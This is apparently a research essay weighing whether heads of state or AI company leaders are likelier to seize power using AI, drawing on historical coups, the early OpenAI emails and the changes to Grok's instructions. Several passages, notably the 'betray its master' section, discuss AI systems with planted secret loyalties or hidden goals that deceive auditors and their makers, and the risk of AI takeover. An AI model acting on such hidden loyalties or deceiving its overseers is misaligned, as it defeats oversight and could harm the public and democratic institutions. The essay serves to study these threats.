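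Then some of the men Yoon was relying on held back. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak's troops didn't do it, and Yoon denied giving the order. The deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, said he had declined to help with a plan to arrest leading politicians. The leaders of both main parties were on the list of targets.

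Just after 1 am, all 190 members present, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. The soldiers began to leave, and at about 4:30 am Yoon agreed to lift martial law. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

Armed special forces already inside the building could surely have dragged out 40 of the 190 members, leaving 150, one vote short of the majority needed to lift martial law. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* credits the military's self-restraint as seemingly the only thing that stopped a complete takeover. This goes a little too far, because restraint would have achieved nothing if the members hadn't climbed the walls and voted. Chin and Wright also stress that Yoon acted without first getting his own party leaders' support,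 which they consider very unusual.

Obedient machines would have changed the night at several points. An automated airspace system would probably have cleared the helicopters as soon as the defence minister authorised them. The officers who held them up were following a routine rather than defying anyone, and Yoon lost forty minutes he couldn't spare. Robots at the gates wouldn't have let members in out of uncertainty or embarrassment, and robots in the building wouldn't have feared prison for dragging them out.

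Yoon might then have prevented the vote, but he would still have faced a hostile public and a divided party, and the country would still have needed people to go to work. AI soldiers alone wouldn't have solved those problems, and he might have lost power within weeks.

Machines built to put the constitution first could also have made things worse for him. They might have refused to enter the Assembly, or withdrawn as soon as the vote passed. Human soldiers did roughly this in the end, but nobody could have been sure at 11 pm that they would.

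### Venezuela: a takeover that took two decades

Hugo Chávez first tried to take power in 1992, as an army officer, in a coup that failed. In 1998 he won a fair election for president of Venezuela, which had had elected governments for forty years. The next year an assembly full of his supporters wrote a new constitution, which gave presidents a longer term and let them seek immediate re-election.

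Chávez faced the strongest resistance in 2002. In April a group of officers removed him for about two days, until loyal soldiers and crowds of supporters brought him back. In December managers and workers at the state oil company went on strike and nearly shut down the industry that funded the government. Chávez survived the strike and dismissed about 18,000 of the strikers. The company became more obedient but lost much of its expertise, and the industry suffered for years. If AI had been able to do the strikers' jobs, he could have made the company obedient without that loss.

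After that, Chávez had fewer people to fear. In 2004 his allies enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with supporters, and in 2009 voters approved ending term limits. Baturo and Tolstrup use him as an example of how a long takeover can change a country's type of regime.

His successor, Nicolás Maduro, was less popular and relied more openly on force. When the opposition won a large majority in the legislature in 2015, the Supreme Court blocked its laws, and in 2017 Maduro set up a rival assembly. After the presidential election of 2024, the authorities declared him the winner without publishing detailed results. Tally sheets collected by the opposition showed he had lost by about two to one, but the generals stayed loyal to him. He lost power only in January 2026, when American forces captured him. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, then took over.

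By the definition used here, Maduro had seized power by 2024 at the latest, because he lost an election and nobody in Venezuela could make him leave. He needed generals, judges and electoral officials to stay in office, and he had to keep them content. A leader with loyal AI would need fewer of these people, and might take less than two decades to learn which of them he could trust.

### Hungary: a takeover that voters stopped

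Viktor Orbán won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to replace the constitution. His party, Fidesz, rewrote the electoral law and forced many senior judges into early retirement, while businessmen friendly to it bought much of the press. In August 2025 Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that Hungary might be the best recent example of democratic backsliding. At the end of that year Nord and colleagues still classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections but doesn't meet the basic standards of democracy.

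Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Fidesz until 2024. Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority, and Orbán conceded on election night. Fidesz had designed an electoral system that rewarded the largest party, which in 2026 was Tisza.

Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* examines 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party that was eroding democracy sought re-election. The incumbents lost 30 of them. They lost 41% of the time in countries that still counted as democracies and 16% of the time in autocracies. In democracies, voters were more likely to remove leaders who used visible repression, such as jailing opponents or shutting down media outlets. Court-packing and tax audits aimed only at the opposition's donors are harder for ordinary voters to notice.

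Orbán never completed a seizure of power, because he could still lose an election, and he did. He differed from Maduro partly in what he was prepared to do after a defeat, and partly in whether enough officials and soldiers would have helped him stay. Hungary belongs to the European Union, and its army had no history of keeping defeated leaders in office. If machines under Orbán's control had been counting the votes and guarding the ministries, his departure would have depended much more on his willingness to leave.

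### Companies that ruled, lobbied or rebelled

The one good precedent for a company taking over a state is the East India Company's takeover of Bengal. In 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the company's soldiers against roughly 50,000 under Bengal's ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, at Plassey. Clive had made a deal with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back a large part of the army during the battle. The company put Mir Jafar on the throne, replaced him three years later because it was dissatisfied with him, and in 1765 obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. From then on, the company ruled Bengal with its own army and courts.

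This closely resembles Davidson's example, in which a loyal tenth of an army wins because the rest do nothing. But Bengal was a foreign country to the company, and the company had a royal charter that let it raise troops and make war. Its directors in London learned of the victory months later, so the usurper was a local commander and not the head of the firm. The company never took power in Britain, where the government was always stronger than it was. Parliament gradually brought it under control after it nearly went bankrupt in the 1770s. The company's soldiers could also always refuse orders, and Parliament ended its rule in 1858, after its Indian soldiers had mutinied.

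American fruit companies helped other people take power instead of taking it themselves. In 1911 Sam Zemurray, a banana trader who later ran United Fruit, paid for a ship, weapons and mercenaries so that the exiled former president Manuel Bonilla could return to Honduras. Bonilla was soon president again and gave Zemurray's business land and tax concessions.

United Fruit had more help in Guatemala in 1954, from the CIA. President Jacobo Árbenz had taken much of the company's unused land and offered compensation based on the low value the company had declared for tax. United Fruit lobbied hard in Washington. The CIA then armed a few hundred exiles and broadcast false reports of a large advancing army. Guatemala's officers feared an American invasion and would not fight for Árbenz, and he resigned.

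Historians disagree about how much United Fruit's lobbying contributed to the 1954 US-backed coup in Guatemala, since the Eisenhower administration already feared communism in the region. The company benefited from the coup and served the US government's purposes, but it didn't control the government. Within days of President Árbenz's resignation, the Justice Department sued United Fruit under antitrust law.

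The Wagner mutiny of June 2023 is the closest modern case of a company attacking the state it worked for. Yevgeny Prigozhin's men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don almost without a fight, shot down several aircraft, and sent a column to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. Most Russian soldiers neither joined him nor tried to stop him. But no senior commander publicly backed him, and within a day or so he accepted a deal and turned back. He died in a plane crash two months later.

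Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the heads of the armed forces, not President Putin, so the Wagner mutiny may not have been an attempt to seize power. Wagner also depended on the state it was defying, which according to Putin had paid it about 86 billion roubles (roughly $1 billion) in the previous year. The mutiny is therefore a precedent for a company failing against a state, though Wagner advanced a long way while the army did little to stop it.

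### How much the choice of cases matters

Powell and Thyne counted only plotters inside the state, so we can't infer anything about companies from the fact that none appear on their list. They also excluded 52 seizures of power by leaders already in office.

A fairer comparison would divide the number of seizures by leaders and by companies by the years in which each group could have tried. Counting each country once for every year it existed, there have been roughly 12,000 country-years since 1950. Zhu's 64 successes therefore give a rate of about 0.5% per country per year. Baturo and Tolstrup's much looser definition gives around 3.5%, although many of their events fall short of a full seizure.

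None of the 500 largest American firms took over the United States in 75 years, or 37,500 company-years. If the first case came next year, the rate would be about 0.003% per company per year, or 0.013% for five frontier AI companies together. The table compares this with several rates for heads of state, first using this rate for companies and then using a very different assumption about them.

| Cases used | Record | Rough chance of success | Odds, head of state to company leader |
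|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who stayed past their limit | 64 successes in about 12,000 country-years | 0.5% a year | 40 to 1 |
| All incumbent takeovers | 495 events since 1918 | 3.5% a year | 260 to 1 |
| American presidents only | None in 237 years | 0.4% a year, if the first came next year | 30 to 1 |
| Companies with their own soldiers | The East India Company won in Bengal, Wagner failed | 50% per attempt | About even, if there is a 10% chance of an attempt within ten years |

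The last row assumes a one-in-ten chance that, within ten years, some company leader gains an advantage like the East India Company's over his own government and tries to use it. If such an attempt has even odds of success, the chance of a takeover is 5%. A president with a 0.5% chance each year also has about a 5% chance over ten years. If the one-in-ten chance were three in ten, the company leader would be three times as likely to succeed as the president. These figures aren't forecasts, but they show that the answer depends mostly on how likely a company is to gain such an advantage, which we can't learn from the historical record.

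The even odds probably overstate companies' chances. They come from two cases that people remember because the companies fought, and plenty of private armies never turned on anyone. The rates for American presidents and large companies are based on zero successes, so they mainly reflect how long each record is. The table has no row for stable democracies, where self-coups hardly ever succeed, because a country drops out of that group once its leader succeeds. Many people would have included Venezuela in that group in 1998.

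No company or head of state in the record had a huge workforce of obedient AI. Heads of state who try to seize power already succeed about four times in five, so AI can't raise their success rate much. But it could greatly increase the number who try, because many presumably hold back now for fear that their generals and party colleagues would desert them, as Yoon's did.

Nearly all the danger from company leaders would have to come from something new. That is a good reason to start by expecting a head of state to be the one who seizes power, and to keep expecting it while AI companies still have close rivals and no armed forces of their own. If one company pulled far ahead and its systems were running much of the army, the 500 largest firms of the past 75 years would no longer be a sensible comparison. The East India Company's seizure of power in Bengal in 1757 would be a better one, though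 a single case is very little evidence.

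## Who would want to try, and what would deter them

Yoon Suk Yeol was the eighth president South Koreans had elected since they won free elections in 1987, and the first of the eight to declare martial law. The other seven could have declared it too. AI may give many more leaders the means to seize power, but most leaders who have had the means have not tried.

Leaders who try to seize power may simply want it. They may also fear losing what they have, as when a chief executive expects the government to nationalise his company, or a president expects to lose an election and then face prosecution. Some sincerely believe the world would be better off with them in charge. Others have no plan, but take power when it becomes easy to take. One person can have several of these motives. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story wants to cure diseases, enjoys being in control and fears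 that officials will push him aside.

The AI Futures Project leaves readers to judge how plausible such a person is, and says any resemblance to real people is coincidental. Forethought doesn't accuse anyone either. What real leaders have said and done offers some evidence about these motives, but none of it shows that Elon Musk, Sam Altman or anyone else is planning to seize power.

### The early OpenAI emails

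In 2017 OpenAI was a small nonprofit, and its founders were discussing how to turn it into a company that could raise billions. In emails later disclosed through Musk's lawsuit, they worried about one person controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of work.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the shares, according to emails and messages that OpenAI (2024) published. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would appoint four directors, and the other founders would have three seats. The board would then grow, probably to sixteen, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes. But each new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's appointees, or any two of the other founders, could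 have blocked every newcomer.

A week later, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they objected to "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had told them that their greatest power was their freedom to leave. They disagreed, arguing that a company on its way to AGI would matter more than anyone in it. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

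Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but Brockman and Sutskever worried that he would change his mind once he could. They feared opportunism rather than a planned dictatorship, and that worry applies to anyone in his position. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. They admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they were thinking about money.

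The shared fear of Hassabis also suggests how leaders could each have a public-spirited reason to want control of AGI themselves, if they all think a rival would misuse it.

Altman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI's founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he also testified that Musk had said he wanted control only at first but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect. By Altman's account, when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Musk's side had evidence against Altman as well, from former directors who testified that they had dismissed him partly for resisting the board's oversight.

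Each side had good reason to make the other look dangerous, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish. The trial didn't settle much, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and he said he would appeal (Axios, *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, 2026). Musk was OpenAI's largest backer at the time of the emails, and people who pay for most of a company usually want to control it. The emails are better evidence that founders wanted power over AGI than that any of them wanted power over a country.

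### Who changed Grok

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its chatbot Grok is the clearest public case of an AI changing to suit a company leader's views. In 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

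The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions, using the instructions xAI had given it at different times. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025), so Musk was far from fully controlling the result. xAI made most of these changes by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A version for businesses, without those instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

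Musk announced some of these changes in public, so they are unlike a secret loyalty. Changing a chatbot's opinions is also much easier than getting an AI to help with a coup. But the episode suggests that a leader with firm control of a company may use that control to bring the AI's views closer to his own.

xAI said that other changes were unauthorised. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, describes an instruction from that February telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who hadn't asked anyone, and said Musk was not involved. In May Grok made claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had got round its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’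 Glitches* (2025), but didn't say who.

If these explanations are true, one employee could change what a widely used AI told the public without anyone's approval. That is worrying whether or not Musk knew. Users noticed the February instruction because xAI let the public read the system prompt, but a loyalty trained into the model would not have appeared in the prompt.

Some of Grok's apparent bias toward Musk was probably accidental. Willison (2025), a programmer, tested Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions and thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended it. In November 2025, Grok called Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had worded their questions to get such answers (Engadget, *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*).

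Grok also praised Hitler that July and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed outdated instructions that had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Probably no leader ordered this, and a company that makes such mistakes would struggle to give a model a loyalty that stays hidden for years.

In early 2026 a source who knew the company told CNN that Musk had resisted guardrails for Grok and was "really unhappy" about limits on its image generator (Gold, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*). Three members of xAI's small safety team announced their departures at around the same time. Users were soon getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real women, and in some cases of what looked like children. The Decoder reported in February that, according to a former employee, Musk had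 pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship.

These sources are anonymous, and their complaints are about Grok's limits, not its loyalty. But when safety staff leave a company that its leader firmly controls, he still has the model, and some of the people most likely to refuse him are gone.

Inferring a leader's orders from a model's answers is risky. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American elections and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. Parikh then repeated 30 of the races with internet search turned off. Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three,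 according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*.

Grok's preference seems to have come mainly from what it searched for and read. But the researchers could not rule out a deliberate instruction, because every request included about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that they could neither see nor remove.

### Leaders with something to lose

Heads of state regularly try to keep power they are supposed to give up. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) studied 234 leaders in 106 countries since 2000 and found that at least a third of those who reached the end of their prescribed term tried to stay longer. Many used legal means such as constitutional amendments, so the share who would attempt a coup is probably much smaller. Still, this is direct evidence of what heads of state do when their terms end, and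 no comparable evidence exists for company leaders.

Some heads of state have good reason to fear leaving office. Before Yoon declared martial law, four former South Korean presidents had gone to prison. Prosecuting former leaders discourages abuses of power, but it also gives a leader who has already committed crimes a reason to stay in office by any means. Immunity from prosecution makes leaving safer, but makes an attempt to stay less risky too.

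Losing power is usually less dangerous for a company leader than for a head of state. If his board dismisses him or the government nationalises his company, he will probably still be rich and free. But he would lose control of what he may consider the most important project in history, and some leaders would fight hard to keep it. Altman fought his dismissal in 2023, though lawfully.

Not every company leader regards a government takeover as a threat. In July 2017 Brockman sent Musk and Sutskever a three-step plan for OpenAI to start as a nonprofit, then become a business, and finally become a "Government project (when: ??)". But it is easier to propose this for a small nonprofit than for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

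### Are ruthless people more likely to reach the top?

Psychologists study the more dangerous kind of ambition through the "dark triad" of narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (which involves a lack of empathy and remorse). Some researchers add sadism.

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with strong dark traits are unusually likely to seek power and to do terrible things with it. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They fear that advanced technology, including AI, could make such a person's rule permanent, and they recommend developing hard-to-fake tests for these traits. Their examples show how much harm one leader can do, but not how common such people are among leaders.

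Politicians rarely take personality tests, so researchers ask experts to rate them. Watts, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2013) used ratings of 42 American presidents by more than a hundred historians and biographers, and found that the presidents were more narcissistic than the general public. The most narcissistic presidents ranked higher for presidential greatness but were also more likely to face impeachment attempts. Nai and Toros (2020) found that, in expert ratings of over 150 leaders from many countries, autocrats scored higher on all three dark traits. The experts already knew which leaders had jailed their opponents, which may have influenced their ratings, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.

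Evidence about executives has different faults. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) studied 111 chief executives of American computer companies. They inferred narcissism from signs such as the size of an executive's photograph in the annual report and the gap between his pay and his deputy's, without testing any of the executives. Executives with more of these signs made bolder acquisitions, and their companies had more extreme results.

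Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed people directly, using a standard checklist for psychopathy. Of 203 managers and professionals at seven companies, eight (3.9%) reached the usual threshold, compared with perhaps 1% of the public. With only eight cases, the true figure could be anywhere from under 2% to over 7%. The companies had picked these people for management training, so they were not a random sample, and most were not chief executives. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) reviewed 92 samples and found only a weak link between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader.

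We can't tell from this evidence whether presidents or chief executives are the more dangerous group, because nobody has measured both in the same way. How they get their jobs may be a better guide. Voters and parties can scrutinize a democratic politician for years, though charming narcissists can do well under that scrutiny. Nobody vets a founder who keeps a majority of the votes in his own company. Many autocrats rose by defeating rivals in contests that reward ruthlessness.

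### An AI that might betray its master

The AI Futures Project points out that an AI loyal to a plotter and an AI that is using him look almost the same from the outside until the second one turns on him. It suggests that this might deter people from trying to seize power.

Daniel Filan made a stronger version of the argument on AXRP. A company leader who succeeds in making an AI secretly loyal has learned that AI can hide its goals, so he should worry that it is hiding some from him too. Even if he is 95% sure that it isn't, he is taking a one-in-twenty chance of bringing on an AI takeover. Filan said that heads of AI companies seem to lead comfortable lives, and that this is a terrible risk to take for more power.

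Davidson wasn't convinced, because knowing that an AI can deceive people gives little reason to think it wants to deceive its maker. The maker may also have rehearsed that specific deception with the AI, whereas an AI scheming on its own would have to work out how to pass tests it had never seen, which is much harder. Davidson therefore expects secret loyalties to become possible before AIs can scheme on their own.

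Davidson also questioned where the 5% risk came from. A company that releases a powerful AI has already accepted some risk that it is misaligned, and training it to be loyal to the chief executive might not add much. Filan replied that a plotter would also have to spread the AI further and faster than he otherwise would. Davidson called this a good point, since a plotter would want his AI in the army before a rival's. He still expects companies to deploy their AI everywhere anyway, and Filan accepted that deploying 20% more probably wouldn't change the outcome. If the risk grew in proportion to deployment, it would rise from 5% to 6%. But a company that would otherwise have kept its AI out of the army would take on nearly all of the risk for the sake of the plot, so the risk mostly deters leaders who are already cautious.

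How much the risk of an AI takeover deters them also depends on what they care about. Suppose an executive values his present life at 100, ruling a country at 110 and an AI takeover at zero. If takeover is the only way the plot can fail, and the risk of it is 5%, the plot is worth 104.5 to him and he goes ahead. If he also cares about everyone else who would suffer, and values a takeover at minus 1,000, the plot is worth only 54.5 and he doesn't try. But if he expects to lose everything unless he acts, and values that future at 20, he goes ahead because 54.5 is still better.

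Filan's argument therefore works well on comfortable people who care about others, but they were the least likely to try. It works less well on someone who is desperate or callous, and it may also fail with someone who believes his rivals' AI would be at least as dangerous as his own.

A head of state has less reason than a company leader to be deterred by the risk that his AI will turn on him. A company leader's AI has to be clever enough to deceive auditors, so it may be clever enough to deceive him. A president who openly demands obedience doesn't need an AI with that skill, and robots good enough to guard a palace may be far from able to take over a country. He can also order tests of the robots' loyalty without revealing his aims, because he has never hidden them.

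But a president usually understands AI less well than the people who build it, and he has to take their word for what it will do. He might ignore or exaggerate the danger of misalignment because he doesn't understand it. Unlike a company leader, he also has to worry that AI that appears obedient to him could be secretly loyal to the chief executive who sold it.

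## Arguments and estimates on which risk is greater

A president can send soldiers into an AI company's offices, but AI companies may one day build machines that can do soldiers' work. Researchers disagree about which advantage would matter more. A few have given numerical estimates of the risk, but these measure different things.

### The case that heads of state are likelier to succeed

This argument has four premises:

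1. To control a country, a plotter has to command its armed forces or keep them from intervening.
2. A head of state already commands those forces and can claim that their machines should obey him. A company leader would have to gain control by deceit or build a force of his own.
3. A head of state can pursue his plan openly, so it doesn't collapse when somebody discovers it.
4. If a head of state and a company leader come into conflict, the head of state can use both force and the law.

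If these claims are true and both leaders have equally good AI, the head of state has the better chance of seizing power. Historical precedent also favors the head of state. Sitting leaders who try to remove the checks on their office succeed about four times in five. The one good precedent for a company taking over a state is from eighteenth-century Bengal, where the company was foreign.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson defends something like the fourth premise in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. He wrote it in March 2026, just after Defense Secretary Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. If a private company built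 nuclear weapons and then set terms for the army, he argues, the government would either make the company submit or destroy it. He expects the government to do the same to a company whose AI comes to rival the armed forces, because the people with guns won't tolerate such a rival.

A problem with the second premise is that a president may have legal command of machines that someone else controls. If one company's AI has designed most of the army's systems and made them secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the president could win a long, open political fight for obedient robots that in fact obey the chief executive.

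The variety of military systems and a choice of suppliers would protect a president somewhat, but not much if no other company's AI was good enough to check the work of the first company's AI.

The fourth premise also assumes that the government would be willing to act against a company whose technology it needs. *Will there be an AI hegemon*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, attributes Anthropic's success in its disputes with the American government largely to the government's need for Anthropic's technology. But a company can hold out in a contract dispute much more easily than it can survive an attempt to seize its data centres.

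### The case that company leaders are likelier to succeed

The opposing argument starts from the AI rather than the army:

1. Someone with AI far stronger than anyone else's could use it to gain control of a state.
2. A company leader will have such AI first, without having to take it from anybody.
3. Few people can see how he uses it, and fewer can stop him.
4. He could finish before the government understood the danger.

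Davidson supports the second premise most fully. He cites a company's default access to its own AI, and he also gave 80,000 Hours an economic reason to expect only one or a few leading companies. AI costs a great deal to develop but very little to supply to one more customer, and competing models are fairly similar. Industries with these features tend towards monopoly. He compared AI with chipmaking, where only the Taiwanese company TSMC could make the most advanced chips.

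To support the first premise, he roughly estimated that a company leader who diverted 1% of the computing power used to develop superhuman AI could have the equivalent of a million very capable people working out how to seize power, which is more help than any plotter has ever had.

Money could also help an AI company's leaders seize power. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a republished podcast interview, Davidson notes that about half of world output goes to pay workers. He thinks a company with a monopoly on advanced AI could eventually receive what people now earn for mental work, which is at least 30% of world output.

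Arms manufacturers have long built powerful weapons without turning them on their own governments. When Daniel Filan raised this on AXRP, Davidson answered that weapons have needed soldiers to use them, and that several manufacturers would have had to conspire. This history would stop being reassuring only if autonomous weapons removed the need for soldiers and one company's AI designed all the weapons, so that manufacturers would not need to conspire.

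Rivals could also stop a company leader from seizing power. *Will there be an AI hegemon* argues that an actor can dominate only if it reaches a self-sustaining level of power, which the post calls "escape velocity", before rivals can recognise the threat and respond together. Napoleon and Nazi Germany expanded quickly at first, but lost once their enemies had time to unite. By this reasoning, one company is much less likely to end up in charge if the transition to superintelligence takes ten years than if it is sudden. The post cites Meta's price cuts and large AI companies' joint support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as early resistance to Anthropic.

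But rivals can unite only against a threat they know about. Everybody could see Napoleon's armies, whereas a company leader using secret loyalties might give nobody a reason to act until late in the plot. A reader of the post adds that copies of one company's AI may coordinate better than people or competing companies can, which would help the company stay ahead of a coalition.

It is harder to say how much speed helps the company leader. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Davidson expects the danger to arise and be resolved, one way or the other, within about four years, perhaps without an election in between. That would give legislators little time to regulate a company, but a president might also not have to face the voters. The AI Futures Project published a story in which a chief executive's plot succeeds, but it thinks a sufficiently concerned government should be able to prevent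 such a plot, and more easily than it could prevent AI from becoming misaligned.

This argument depends mostly on its first premise, which has the least evidence behind it. Davidson finds it unclear whether exclusive access to AI would be enough even for a president to seize power. A president starts with an army and legal authority, which a chief executive lacks.

### Who puts whom first

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks those who might use AI to hold or seize power (covered in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 26 January 2026). He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies.

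He ranks these dangers by "severity", so the ranking combines how likely each danger is with how bad it would be. It also covers more than seizures of power, because a government can use AI to repress its people or conquer its neighbours without changing who rules.

Amodei looked for actors with the most access to AI, the most existing political power, or a history of repression. AI companies score highly only on access. He writes that they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so building the tools of an autocracy would often be illegal for them, or at least very suspicious. He thinks they could still use their products to brainwash their enormous number of users.

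He has an obvious interest in this ranking, which places his own industry below three kinds of government. His first recommendation, to stop selling chips and chipmaking tools to China, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But he admits that the subject is awkward for him and says that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies. He also suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. His reason for ranking companies lower is reasonable despite his interest.

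Critics mostly attack the top of Amodei's list. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an autocratic country isn't necessarily an aggressive one, and that Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's AI. The objection is fair if the question is which country threatens others. It matters less to how likely a seizure of power is, since a Chinese leader who made himself impossible to remove would have seized power even if he never threatened another country.

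Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) criticizes Amodei for discussing democracies and autocracies without addressing how to regard work with American agencies under the current government. That is partly unfair, because he ranks democracies as the second-greatest risk and warns that their safeguards are eroding in places. But he also wants to arm democracies with AI, which would help a president who planned to seize power.

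Davidson hasn't ranked the two overall. He told AXRP that there were considerations on both sides, then stressed that the company faces a much higher technical hurdle because its loyal systems have to be secret. Forethought's report doesn't rank them overall either. It ranks leaders within AI projects first for only one method, secret loyalties, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, and an AI project might belong to a government.

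Few writers rank company leaders as the greater risk without some such qualification. A reader commenting on *Will there be an AI hegemon* comes close. If the transition to superintelligence is fast, this reader doubts that humans will control it, but expects any human control to lie with the developer rather than with the government of the country where it is based.

People often conflate this question with the question of who ought to have the power. Palmer Luckey warned in Fortune (2026) that letting executives overrule elected leaders would produce a "corporatocracy". He founded the defence contractor Anduril, so he has an interest in companies doing what the Pentagon wants. Thompson would also rather the American government held the power than Amodei, but he predicts that a company would lose a direct contest with the state.

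Sam Altman has called for a public debate about whether an elected government or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI, according to Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. Some people side with neither. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, has spent years asking for more government oversight of frontier AI, and critics called him a hypocrite when he opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. His views are consistent, because someone who fears both kinds of leader can want governments to inspect AI companies but not to command them.

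### What surveys have asked

Surveys have covered related questions but not this one directly. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, almost 70% expected frontier AI companies to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035, and 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. The experts' main worries included regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the bodies meant to regulate them. But a company can have a lot of leverage without seizing power, as oil companies and banks have.

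Other expert surveys divide up the risks differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about "power centralization", which covers any group that gains power through AI and also the unequal sharing of AI's benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey that asked forecasters how likely the ten largest economies were to slide into authoritarianism, which is closer to the danger from heads of state.

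US polls show distrust of both technology companies and government. In a June 2026 poll, 1,002 registered voters saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country than big government (Fox News, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 2026). But Pew Research Center (2026) found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

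Pew's figures also suggest that people judge the government partly by who is running it. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government on AI. In 2026, under Donald Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Polls like these are better evidence of trust in current leaders than of the chance of a coup.

### The probability estimates

On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, similar to his estimate for AI takeover. He called the number "very made up". In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he gave the same 10% for the next thirty years and guessed about 2% if existing political trends continued without AI.

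Davidson's estimate of 10% over thirty years averages about 0.35% a year. Since the Second World War, leaders worldwide have stayed in office past their term limits at a rate of roughly 0.5% per country per year. So his estimate would make the United States with advanced AI a little safer than an average country has been without it. But he thinks most of the risk will come during a short period of very fast progress.

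The 2% matters when comparing presidents with company leaders, because presidents account for almost all of it. Leaving generals aside for simplicity, if AI kept that 2% in place and added eight percentage points, company leaders would have to account for more than five of the added points to be the greater danger. At exactly five, presidents would account for the other three as well as the original 2%, so each group would pose a 5% risk.

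On AXRP, Davidson also explained roughly how he reached his figure. He thought it likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to increase their influence. He was less sure that an executive would go as far as planting a secret loyalty, or that the plan would then work. If each of these last two steps has a 40% chance, the second given the first, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the two earlier steps have an 80% chance each, the overall chance is 0.16 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 10%.

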